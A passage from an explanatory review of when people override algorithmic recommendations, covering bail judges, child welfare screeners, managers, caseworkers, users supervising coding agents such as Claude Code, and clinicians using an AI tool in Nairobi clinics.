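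Court data can show whether a judge was wrong to release a defendant whom an algorithm recommended detaining, but not whether a judge was wrong to detain one whom it recommended releasing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. Because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, slightly more than half of all the overrides were decisions to detain, and the data can't show whether those were mistakes.

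The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what researchers assume about how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. They therefore need some source of random variation, or a standard other than the outcome.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Under the law in this city, judges could consider only the risk of *misconduct*, meaning that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ended. The algorithm scored that risk using facts such as age, criminal history and current charges. Judges usually decided from a written report that listed the scores and the facts behind them. It also contained facts the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address, details of the alleged crime and any concerns court staff had.

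A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people than its designers did, or because they disagree with its risk scores. Angelova and colleagues isolated disagreement about risk by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

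The judge had detained some of those low-scoring people, so their behaviour had to come from an estimate:

1. Take all the defendants with scores at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released. Judges who work the same shifts get similar defendants, more or less by chance.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. Nobody is missing at that point, so the line shows how much misconduct there would be if the court released the whole group.
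4. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, then compare every judge with it.

The line often didn't need to go far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. After allowing for chance, Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked people to release at random, though this figure has a wide margin of error. Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges who did worse and better than the algorithm in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

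If the court had released everyone, the estimated misconduct rate would have been 14.7%. Among the 83% of defendants it did release, the rate was 15.9%. Taken at face value, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% for the detained defendants, so on average the judges detained the safer ones. The 9% is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 incidents per 100 defendants to nearly 15.

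The result could be misleading if judges had other aims, for example, if those who seemed unskilled cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates. But when Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, which was a simple points system. Against a more sophisticated algorithm, the figure rose to 95%.

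### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues then divided the judges into high-skill and low-skill groups. They defined "high-skill" generously, including any judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. A judge whose early cases suggested a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's was still about 0.7 points above it in later cases.

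The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and had similar amounts of experience. Police work was the only background that clearly mattered. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

To test whether the better judges used extra information, the researchers modeled each group's release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. Following either model would have led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly worse than the algorithm's, so the two groups seem to have treated those inputs similarly. But the high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference must come from something outside the algorithm's inputs, which the test on emergency patients also looked for.

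Some of the low-skill judges' mistakes are easy to identify. They were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts are weak predictors of risk. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors, such as a perceived threat to others, which do predict misconduct. When 28 of the judges answered a survey about how they set cash bail, the low-skill judges put more weight on race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In this case, the judges' stated reasons broadly matched their recorded decisions.

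Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case before them. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they released other defendants 5.6 percentage points less often over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually released the arrested defendant. High-skill judges barely changed. Across all the judges, the stricter decisions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate. The reaction resembles the way people abandon an algorithm after watching it fail, except that the failure was usually a colleague's.

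The source of the better judges' advantage is less clear. The extra facts the researchers could code from the reports explained almost none of the 1.5-point advantage. High-skill judges were also 12.8 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9.3 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, part of the advantage came from managing risk after release rather than predicting it.

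### Randomising what the judge sees

A more direct approach is to give judges a recommendation in some cases and not in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants on their age and criminal history. Staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation if the case number was even. The recommendation was either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases people on a signed promise to return. The judge always had a police account of the arrest, and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, which the PSA doesn't use.

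Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 people. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it. The judge would therefore have agreed with most recommendations anyway, and showing them increased agreement by roughly one case in 18.

Whether those changes were improvements depends partly on how the people who got cash bail would have behaved without it, which nobody knows. Let *G* be the share of people who would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Because assignment was random, *G* should be about the same in both groups, so we can compare them without knowing its value. The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and the table shows both, calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues give.

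| | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (a mistake) | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Cash bail that wasn't needed (a mistake) | *G* − 52.4% | *G* − 53.1% |
| All mistakes | *G* − 30.0% | *G* − 31.8% |

Subtracting one total from the other removes *G*. The judge's error rate was nearly two percentage points lower with the PSA, but in a trial of this size that could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who developed the method, found no significant improvement for new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates. They also found no sign that the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override, whether the PSA had recommended cash bail or a signature bond.

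The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined bail, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its results. Even so, following the PSA alone would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two comparisons are different. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge working alone imposed it in 25%. A stricter policy leads to more unnecessary bail even if it ranks people by risk equally well, so the judge's advantage may have come from being more lenient. Comparing judges at the same release rate is meant to rule out this effect.

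In a similar trial in Utah, the judges were much harsher than the PSA. Figures for 9,855 cases in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) imply that judges disagreed with the recommendation about 58% of the time when they couldn't see it and 52% when they could. In nearly all of these disagreements, the PSA recommended release and the judge imposed cash bail. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by about six percentage points in both Utah and Wisconsin, although the Utah judges overrode it twice as often as the Wisconsin judge.

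When judges saw the PSA and it recommended release, 11.8% of the people they released without bail had a new arrest within two years, compared with 14.8% of those given cash bail. The judges may have set cash bail for somewhat riskier people, some of whom spent part of the two years in jail, where they couldn't be arrested again. But about 85% of the people given cash bail had no new arrest, and the raw figures can't show whether bail was the reason.

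Imai and colleagues use the Utah trial to argue that a risk score gives judges only part of the information they need. It estimates what a person will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would change that. Bail might prevent one person from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and push a third person towards crime, perhaps by making them lose their job. A judge who releases a high-risk person without bail because it wouldn't help can be right even if the score is accurate.

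These trials are typical of research on risk scores in criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed that research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have had modest effects at most on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence about when this helps.

### A technical fault, car parts and job tests

A technical fault in Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool created something close to an experiment by showing staff wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones, which became available later.

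This avoids the selective labels problem because the standard is the correct score, not what happened to the family. Suppose the tool shows a high score for two families, but only one should have had it. If staff simply followed the score, they would be equally likely to investigate both. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that this held even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

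The staff didn't know about the fault, so they must have been responding to other information, such as the caller's account or the family's records. This is some of the best field evidence that people can catch a system's errors. It doesn't show that they would do better than a tool that was working properly, because their decisions were judged against the correct score.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment with a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's decisions about what to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by about 6% overall. They raised it for products in the growth stage, when sales were still rising, but lowered it for mature and declining products. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history for new parts. A merchant might know that a popular car model is getting old enough to need a certain repair before that shows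 up in the sales data. The data for a part that has sold steadily for ten years already reflect most of what the merchant knows.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied companies that used a test to rate applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could make exceptions by hiring someone with a lower rating while a better-rated applicant was available. Since nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, the researchers compared managers. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If the exceptions had reflected useful knowledge, those workers should have stayed longer. Some well-rated applicants were passed over and hired later, and they tended to stay longer than the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them.

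Employers care about more than length of stay, and a manager might accept a shorter one from a more productive worker. Still, the managers' pattern is similar to the judges'. Interviews give managers plenty of information that the test lacks, but acting on it made the hires worse on average.

### Decisions with no right answer

Some decisions have no outcome that could show whether they were correct. A university admitting students, for example, weighs academic promise, essays, family circumstances and the mix of students it wants. Lee and colleagues therefore examined only whether an algorithm's score changed the admissions decision.

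Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years, and both predicted admission about equally well. The models' scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. Since either model was a reasonable choice, this avoided deliberately giving anyone a misleading score.

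When the two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of the applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The officers could also read recommendation letters and counsellors' reports, which the models didn't have.

However, the experiment can't rule out an effect of about one percentage point, which would be a quarter of these applicants' chance of admission. It also doesn't show that the officers could tell a reliable score from an arbitrary one, because officers who ignored the scores completely, including anything useful in them, would have produced the same result. All the officers saw a score from one model or the other, so the researchers couldn't test whether having a score made a difference.

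### When overrides are in short supply

People sometimes follow a recommendation they disagree with because they can override only a limited number. In homeless services, a caseworker who wants to move a household from an emergency shelter into scarce transitional housing needs a free place, and may need a manager's goodwill. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model this as a limited budget of overrides, in which a caseworker should use one now only if the benefit is greater than the expected value of saving it for later.

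Suppose the caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. Overriding has no benefit in half of all cases and an average benefit of 10 in the other half. Saving the override for the last case is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the caseworker should use it now if the current benefit is above 5.

When the caseworker should override depends on how the benefits vary. If every useful override is worth exactly 10, the caseworker should use it at the first opportunity. If nine in ten are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91, perhaps because it gets a family away from immediate danger, the average is still 10, but the caseworker should pass up most useful overrides and wait for one worth 91. Pokharel and colleagues prove that multiplying all the benefits by the same amount doesn't change how often the ideal caseworker overrides, so only the shape of the distribution matters.

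The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis. Caseworkers made more exceptions in favour of a type of housing when places in it had recently opened up, and they made the most exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. The model can explain these patterns, but so can staff schedules and the times when new households arrive. The researchers also had to infer the standard rule from past decisions, so an "override" here is a departure from the usual pattern, not necessarily from a recommendation that the caseworker saw. The patterns don't show whether the exceptions helped the households, but they do suggest that an override rate can change because more beds are free, even if nobody's opinion of the recommendations has changed.

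### Information, feedback and incentives

Extra information seems to be necessary for useful overrides but not sufficient. It probably helped merchants with new car parts, and it allowed child welfare staff to resist wrong scores. But all the judges in the mid-Atlantic city got the same kind of report, and most would have done better to follow the algorithm. The merchants' results suggest that it is more practical to ask whether the system lacks data that matter for a given kind of case than whether people know something extra, since merchants presumably know a lot about mature products too.

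Feedback might help people learn which of their extra facts are worth using, but the selective labels problem affects them as well as researchers. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never about a detained one who wouldn't have. A merchant can see that a part is unsold, but not the sales lost by leaving another part out. People therefore learn about only one kind of mistake, which could make judges harsher over time. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges got poor feedback even on that kind, because a new arrest usually went to a different judge. That may be why experience didn't make them better. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges which of the people they released went on to commit misconduct. This might help, but it would still leave out the needless detentions. None of these studies tested feedback directly, so its importance is a reasonable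 guess.

The evidence on incentives is better, and it suggests that pressure changes how often people override recommendations more than how well they do it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Judges have an obvious reason at that point to avoid releasing someone who might end up in the news. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the election, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

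A recommendation can also make people more lenient. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's recommendation can share the blame if it goes wrong. This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that people fear going against advice and being wrong.

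Sometimes people override a recommendation because they have a different goal. Judges in Virginia received risk scores for sentencing, and Lee and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac showing that the judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, but many judges also consider youth a reason for mercy. The scores produced none of the public safety gains their designers had expected. Whether these overrides were mistakes depends on whether sentencing should aim only to prevent crime.

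### Effects on racial disparities

Overrides have narrowed racial gaps in some places and widened them in others. In Allegheny County, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated would have been 20% under the algorithm alone, but call screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%, according to research by Cheng and colleagues that Lee and colleagues cite. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which increased the disparity in detention.

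These two results measure different things. A smaller gap in investigation rates could mean that screeners spared Black families needless investigations, but it could also mean that they missed some children in danger. Angelova and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by comparing white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk of misconduct. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, and judges who were more accurate also tended to be fairer. After a judge heard about somebody else's violent crime, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by under one point, which could be chance, for white defendants.

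In Dane County, showing the judge the PSA had little effect on racial differences, though it may have widened an existing gap between men and women. Letting the PSA decide alone would probably have been worse for non-white people, because the increase in unnecessary cash bail was especially large for them. In the admissions experiment, one of the two models gave somewhat higher scores to applicants from under-represented minorities, but showing reviewers its scores had no detectable effect on those applicants' chances of admission.

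## Usage records from AI assistants and agents

A judge makes one decision about a risk score, but a programmer who gives an AI agent a task may make dozens as the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands. The programmer can refuse a step, interrupt the agent, ask for corrections, edit the result, undo it or take over the work, so there is no single override rate for these systems.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fix a bug. The programmer approves 39 of them and rejects one, then rewrites a quarter of the code before using it. The override rate is 2.5% if measured by steps, 25% if measured by code and 100% if measured by tasks, since the programmer changed part of the agent's solution.

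### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let Claude Code act without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

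Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that people who approve each step can refuse a bad one, while people who let the agent run have to interrupt it. If so, the higher rate doesn't mean that experienced users trust the agent less. They may also give it harder tasks, which need more correction.

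Interruptions are only a small share of the corrections users make. *SWE-chat* (2026) covers 5,785 Claude Code sessions, according to *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), from developers who agreed to share their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, they let it finish and then asked it to correct something. Together, interruptions and corrections followed 50.2% of prompts. The override rate is therefore about 5% if only interruptions are counted, or about 50% if later corrections are included.

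Developers who left all the coding to the agent pushed back about as often as those who wrote some of it themselves, but their code introduced security vulnerabilities at 3.2 times the rate of code that developer and agent wrote together. They may have objected to faults they could see, such as a button in the wrong place, and missed the vulnerabilities. The two groups may also have been building different things.

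### The reasons for interrupting

Anthropic lists the most common reasons why people interrupted Claude Code:

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

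A Claude model inferred these reasons for interrupting Claude from a sample of 500,000 interruptions and their surrounding context, then grouped similar reasons together. The users themselves weren't asked. Anthropic's staff merged some closely related groups and edited their names. They checked the model's classifications against internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading the underlying conversations, and outsiders can't check the classifications.

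The largest category, at 32%, also combines two complaints. A user who types "our server runs an older version of Python" is supplying missing context, while one who types "you deleted the wrong file" is correcting a mistake. Missing context could account for nearly all of the category or very little of it.

Weak explanation isn't on the list, though the list covers only 68% of interruptions. It may be missing because users who don't understand what the agent is doing can ask it. The managers in the SAS survey were answering about all kinds of AI, including systems that can't answer questions.

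An agent can also ask for the context it lacks. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get passwords or other access in 12%. Asking could help with a problem in the pilot-selection experiment, where students seldom thought to give their chatbot the facts it was missing.

Records differ on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic found that it did, especially on complex tasks. In *SWE-chat*, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The logs shared in *SWE-chat* come from a small, self-selected group of developers, but other people can examine them.

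### Why maintainers reject agents' code

Many agents now submit their work to open-source projects as *pull requests*, proposed changes that maintainers can merge into the code or close. Three research teams have read samples of those closed without being merged. All three used AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from January to August 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

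Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected changes of all kinds by agents. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, compared 545 rejected changes by five agents, 109 from each, with 109 rejected changes by people. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes and sampled 306. The table gives the main reasons they found for rejecting agents' work.

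| Reason | 600 changes of all kinds | 545 changes by five agents | 306 bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review, or no clear reason | 38.0% | 69.0% | 49.3% |
| Inactivity | Included above | 7.5% | 17.3% |
| Duplicate, or replaced by another change | 23.7% | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Failed automated tests | 16.5% | Not listed | 6.9% |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 5.7% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| Poor description or misunderstood task | 1.2% | Not listed | 0.7% |
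| Agent couldn't get necessary information | Not listed | 0.4% | Not listed |

Only Nakashima and colleagues had a category for missing information. It contained just two changes, in which the agent had no access to something it needed, such as private data. A broader definition would include many more changes. In Ehsani's sample, 175 changes (29%) were duplicates, unwanted features, poorly described or submitted to the wrong branch of the project. An agent that knew the project's plans and current work might have avoided many of these.

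But human contributors often lack that knowledge too. People's rejected changes lost out to another solution more often than agents' did (15.6% against 9.2%). The categories also overlap. Abujadallah and colleagues suggest that some agents' code failed the tests because the agents lacked information about how to set up and run that project's tests, in which case missing context caused some of the technical failures.

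Faulty code looks like a minor reason for rejection mainly because so many rejections have no known reason. If we count failed tests as faulty code, it explains 22% of the 600 rejections in Ehsani's study, but 40% of the 334 for which the researchers could identify a reason.

Maintainers also gave no reason for rejecting 62.4% of the rejected human-written changes, so their silence doesn't seem specific to AI. They rarely say that they distrust AI. Nakashima and colleagues found one such case among the 545, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a share of 1.8% for security-related changes. However, a maintainer who dislikes AI code can close a request without saying so.

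*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines code for setting up servers and other computing resources, and offers some indirect evidence of algorithm aversion. Within the same project, maintainers merged openly AI-written changes less often than human ones for nearly every type of change. Changes from agents whose involvement wasn't disclosed had no such disadvantage. Algorithm aversion could explain the difference, but developers may also check an agent's work more carefully before submitting it under their own name.

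### Rejections that are not overrides

Some requests are closed without anyone rejecting them. The agent Devin automatically closes its own requests when nobody responds, and inactivity accounted for 32.1% of its sample in Nakashima's data. In other cases, a developer was only trying out an agent and never meant to use the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), based on 717 manually inspected requests, concludes that outcomes alone aren't enough to judge an agent's performance.

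Maintainers' decisions are also inconsistent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that their projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes. They would therefore have overridden about 32% of the changes from an agent whose code was as good as accepted human code.

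When an AI agent lacks context, people may correct its work more often than they reject it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research by Khelifi and colleagues, who found that most human interventions in agents' requests were guidance, such as enforcing the project's conventions or explaining its circumstances. A maintainer might supply missing context by telling an agent to use the project's existing date function, and then merge the result. Studies of only rejected code will miss these cases.

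### METR's trial and unwritten knowledge

An earlier METR experiment suggests how much time people can lose by using a tool that lacks their knowledge. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster and afterwards believed it had, but it made them about 20% slower.

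The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading a lot of code they threw away. One likely reason is that they knew things about their projects that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code had to stay. An AI system can't look these things up, and explaining them can take longer than doing the task themselves.

These figures are now out of date. METR began a new experiment with more recent tools in August 2025, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because many more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. If AI would have helped those developers most, the experiment would underestimate AI's benefits. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but the data are too weak to show how much more.

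### What the logs leave out

Usage logs tend to have the opposite problem, because people who give up on a tool drop out of the data. The experienced users in Anthropic's data are by definition those who kept using Claude Code. If people who rarely interrupt the agent are more likely to give it up, the interruption rate among those who remain will rise, just as the override rate in the hypothetical office fell when the sceptics stopped opening the tool. Anthropic's figures aren't enough to rule this out as an explanation for part of the increase.

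Logs also record acceptance without showing whether anyone checked the work. A developer who reads a change carefully and one who clicks "approve" without reading it leave the same entry. With automatic approval, the developer doesn't need to click at all.

Usage records can also miss edits made after the agent has finished. A developer can accept an agent's code on Monday and rewrite it by hand on Thursday, when the agent is no longer running. Merged pull requests can hide overrides too, because reviewers sometimes add their own changes before merging. To find these overrides, researchers would have to compare the code the agent wrote with the code that stayed in the project.

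### Unresolved warnings in Kenyan clinics

Most logs also make it hard to tell what people would have done without the system. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, found a way to tell. Its tool, AI Consult, used the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. Green meant no concerns, yellow meant optional advice, and red meant a serious warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could then ignore.

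Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. For the others, the tool ran without showing them anything, so the researchers could see which warnings would have appeared and whether the clinicians would have resolved them anyway.

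The main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last result for at least one part of the visit was still red. At first this share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians saw the warnings, so the warnings were making little difference. Later it fell to 20% among clinicians who saw them and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

Penda had made several changes. Staff watched clinicians work and found that the tool was often too slow, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, colleagues coached clinicians and discussed real cases in which a warning had improved care. Penda also told each clinician how often they left visits in red and how they ranked against their peers. These changes came too close together to show which mattered most.

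Clinicians did not act on some warnings for reasons that neither more context nor a better explanation would fix. A clinician who has already told a patient the treatment plan may find it awkward to change it. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine. In other cases the tool lacked context, such as which tests the clinics could perform, and Penda added this information to the tool's instructions.

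The drop in unresolved warnings seems to have come with better care. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool after the active rollout began. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4% and could have been due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

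Even so, Penda shouldn't aim for zero unresolved warnings. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the final result for the diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. The warnings were informative, but in more than half of the red cases the physicians saw no serious error in the diagnosis. These percentages are rough because the physicians' agreement about errors was only fair. Clinicians under pressure to improve their ranking could also have cleared a warning by changing the notes rather than the treatment, since the notes were the tool's only input.

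At least in an earlier version, the tool sometimes gave dangerous advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits. Penda's own audit of 100 cases, however, found nothing unsafe.

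*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger randomised trial of AI Consult, with 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, which was not a significant difference. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but that could easily be chance. Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

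An expert panel also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Counting partial rejections as overrides raises the override rate from 23.2% to 80.5%.

The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified, counting both overrides and decisions to follow the advice. At most 35% of the 805 overrides were therefore justified. If the panel approved of every decision to follow the advice fully, the share was 11%, or 89 overrides. Reviewers of drug alerts in Seoul had judged about 96% of overrides justified, but most of those alerts were irrelevant.

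The Kenyan clinicians may have had better reasons than these figures suggest. The panel members weren't in the consulting room. If a patient mentioned that a drug had made them ill before and the clinician didn't record it, a sensible override would have looked like a mistake to them.

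## Designs for reliable human oversight, and how they fared in trials

The clinicians in Nairobi could ignore any warning they disagreed with. That freedom improves decisions only if people use it in the right cases, and in many experiments they don't. Researchers have tried changing what users are asked, how far they can depart from a recommendation, when they see advice and how much they get. Each change addresses a different cause of bad overrides, but most take extra time or prevent some good overrides as well as bad ones.

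### When the power to override doesn't help

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how US high school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, though the two sources gave almost identical numbers. Of the participants, 108 had to submit the recommendation unchanged and the other 184 could adjust it.

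Participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly worse as a result. They were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for people who had to accept the recommendations. They adjusted the least accurate quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%), and by less when they did (9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3).

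A likely reason for this is that participants had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. The model's biggest errors presumably involved students whose results didn't match their profiles, such as a strong student who was ill on the day, and nobody could have identified those students from the profiles. Laziness doesn't explain the result, because the form already contained the recommended number and participants could have submitted it unchanged. The experiment is good evidence that permission to override is useless to people who have no extra information, but weaker evidence about people who do, such as the child welfare staff who resisted wrong scores during the technical fault.

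Even useful information may not be enough to make oversight reliable. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In the 2023 experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

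The researchers told staff with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them on screen how gender and nationality had affected each grade. Staff were still as likely to follow this AI as the fair one. They had slightly favoured women without AI, but with the generic AI they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

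Staff often overrode the AI, so obedience doesn't explain these results. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, staff chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But frequent overriding removes a bias only if people override the biased recommendations more often than the others. If an AI always prefers the man in a pair and a manager overrides it at random 45% of the time, men still get 55% of the jobs.

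Money may have discouraged staff from correcting the generic AI. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI completely. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

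### Asking for the missing fact

When people have facts that a system lacks, they often mix those facts with their own, less accurate reading of data the system has already used. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking users how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it hasn't used, instead of asking them for a new forecast. The algorithm then treats the answer as another input.

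In the week of the school order, the manager of the invented coat shop would simply answer "60 more".

A simplified version of the argument shows when this helps. Suppose the algorithm interprets the sales history perfectly but misses private facts that typically change sales by 20 coats. The manager knows these facts but judges their effect with a typical random error of 10. If asked for a complete forecast, the manager also has to interpret the sales history, which adds a separate random error of 20. Let *S* be the variance, or squared typical size, of the private effect and *N* the variance of the random error in the manager's answer. If the algorithm gives that answer the best possible weight, then:

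variance of the remaining error = *S* × *N* / (*S* + *N*)

Here *S* is 20² = 400. *N* is 20² + 10² = 500 for a complete forecast and 10² = 100 for an adjustment.

| What the manager provides | Typical error of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 coats |
| A complete forecast | about 15 coats |
| An adjustment for private facts | about 9 coats |

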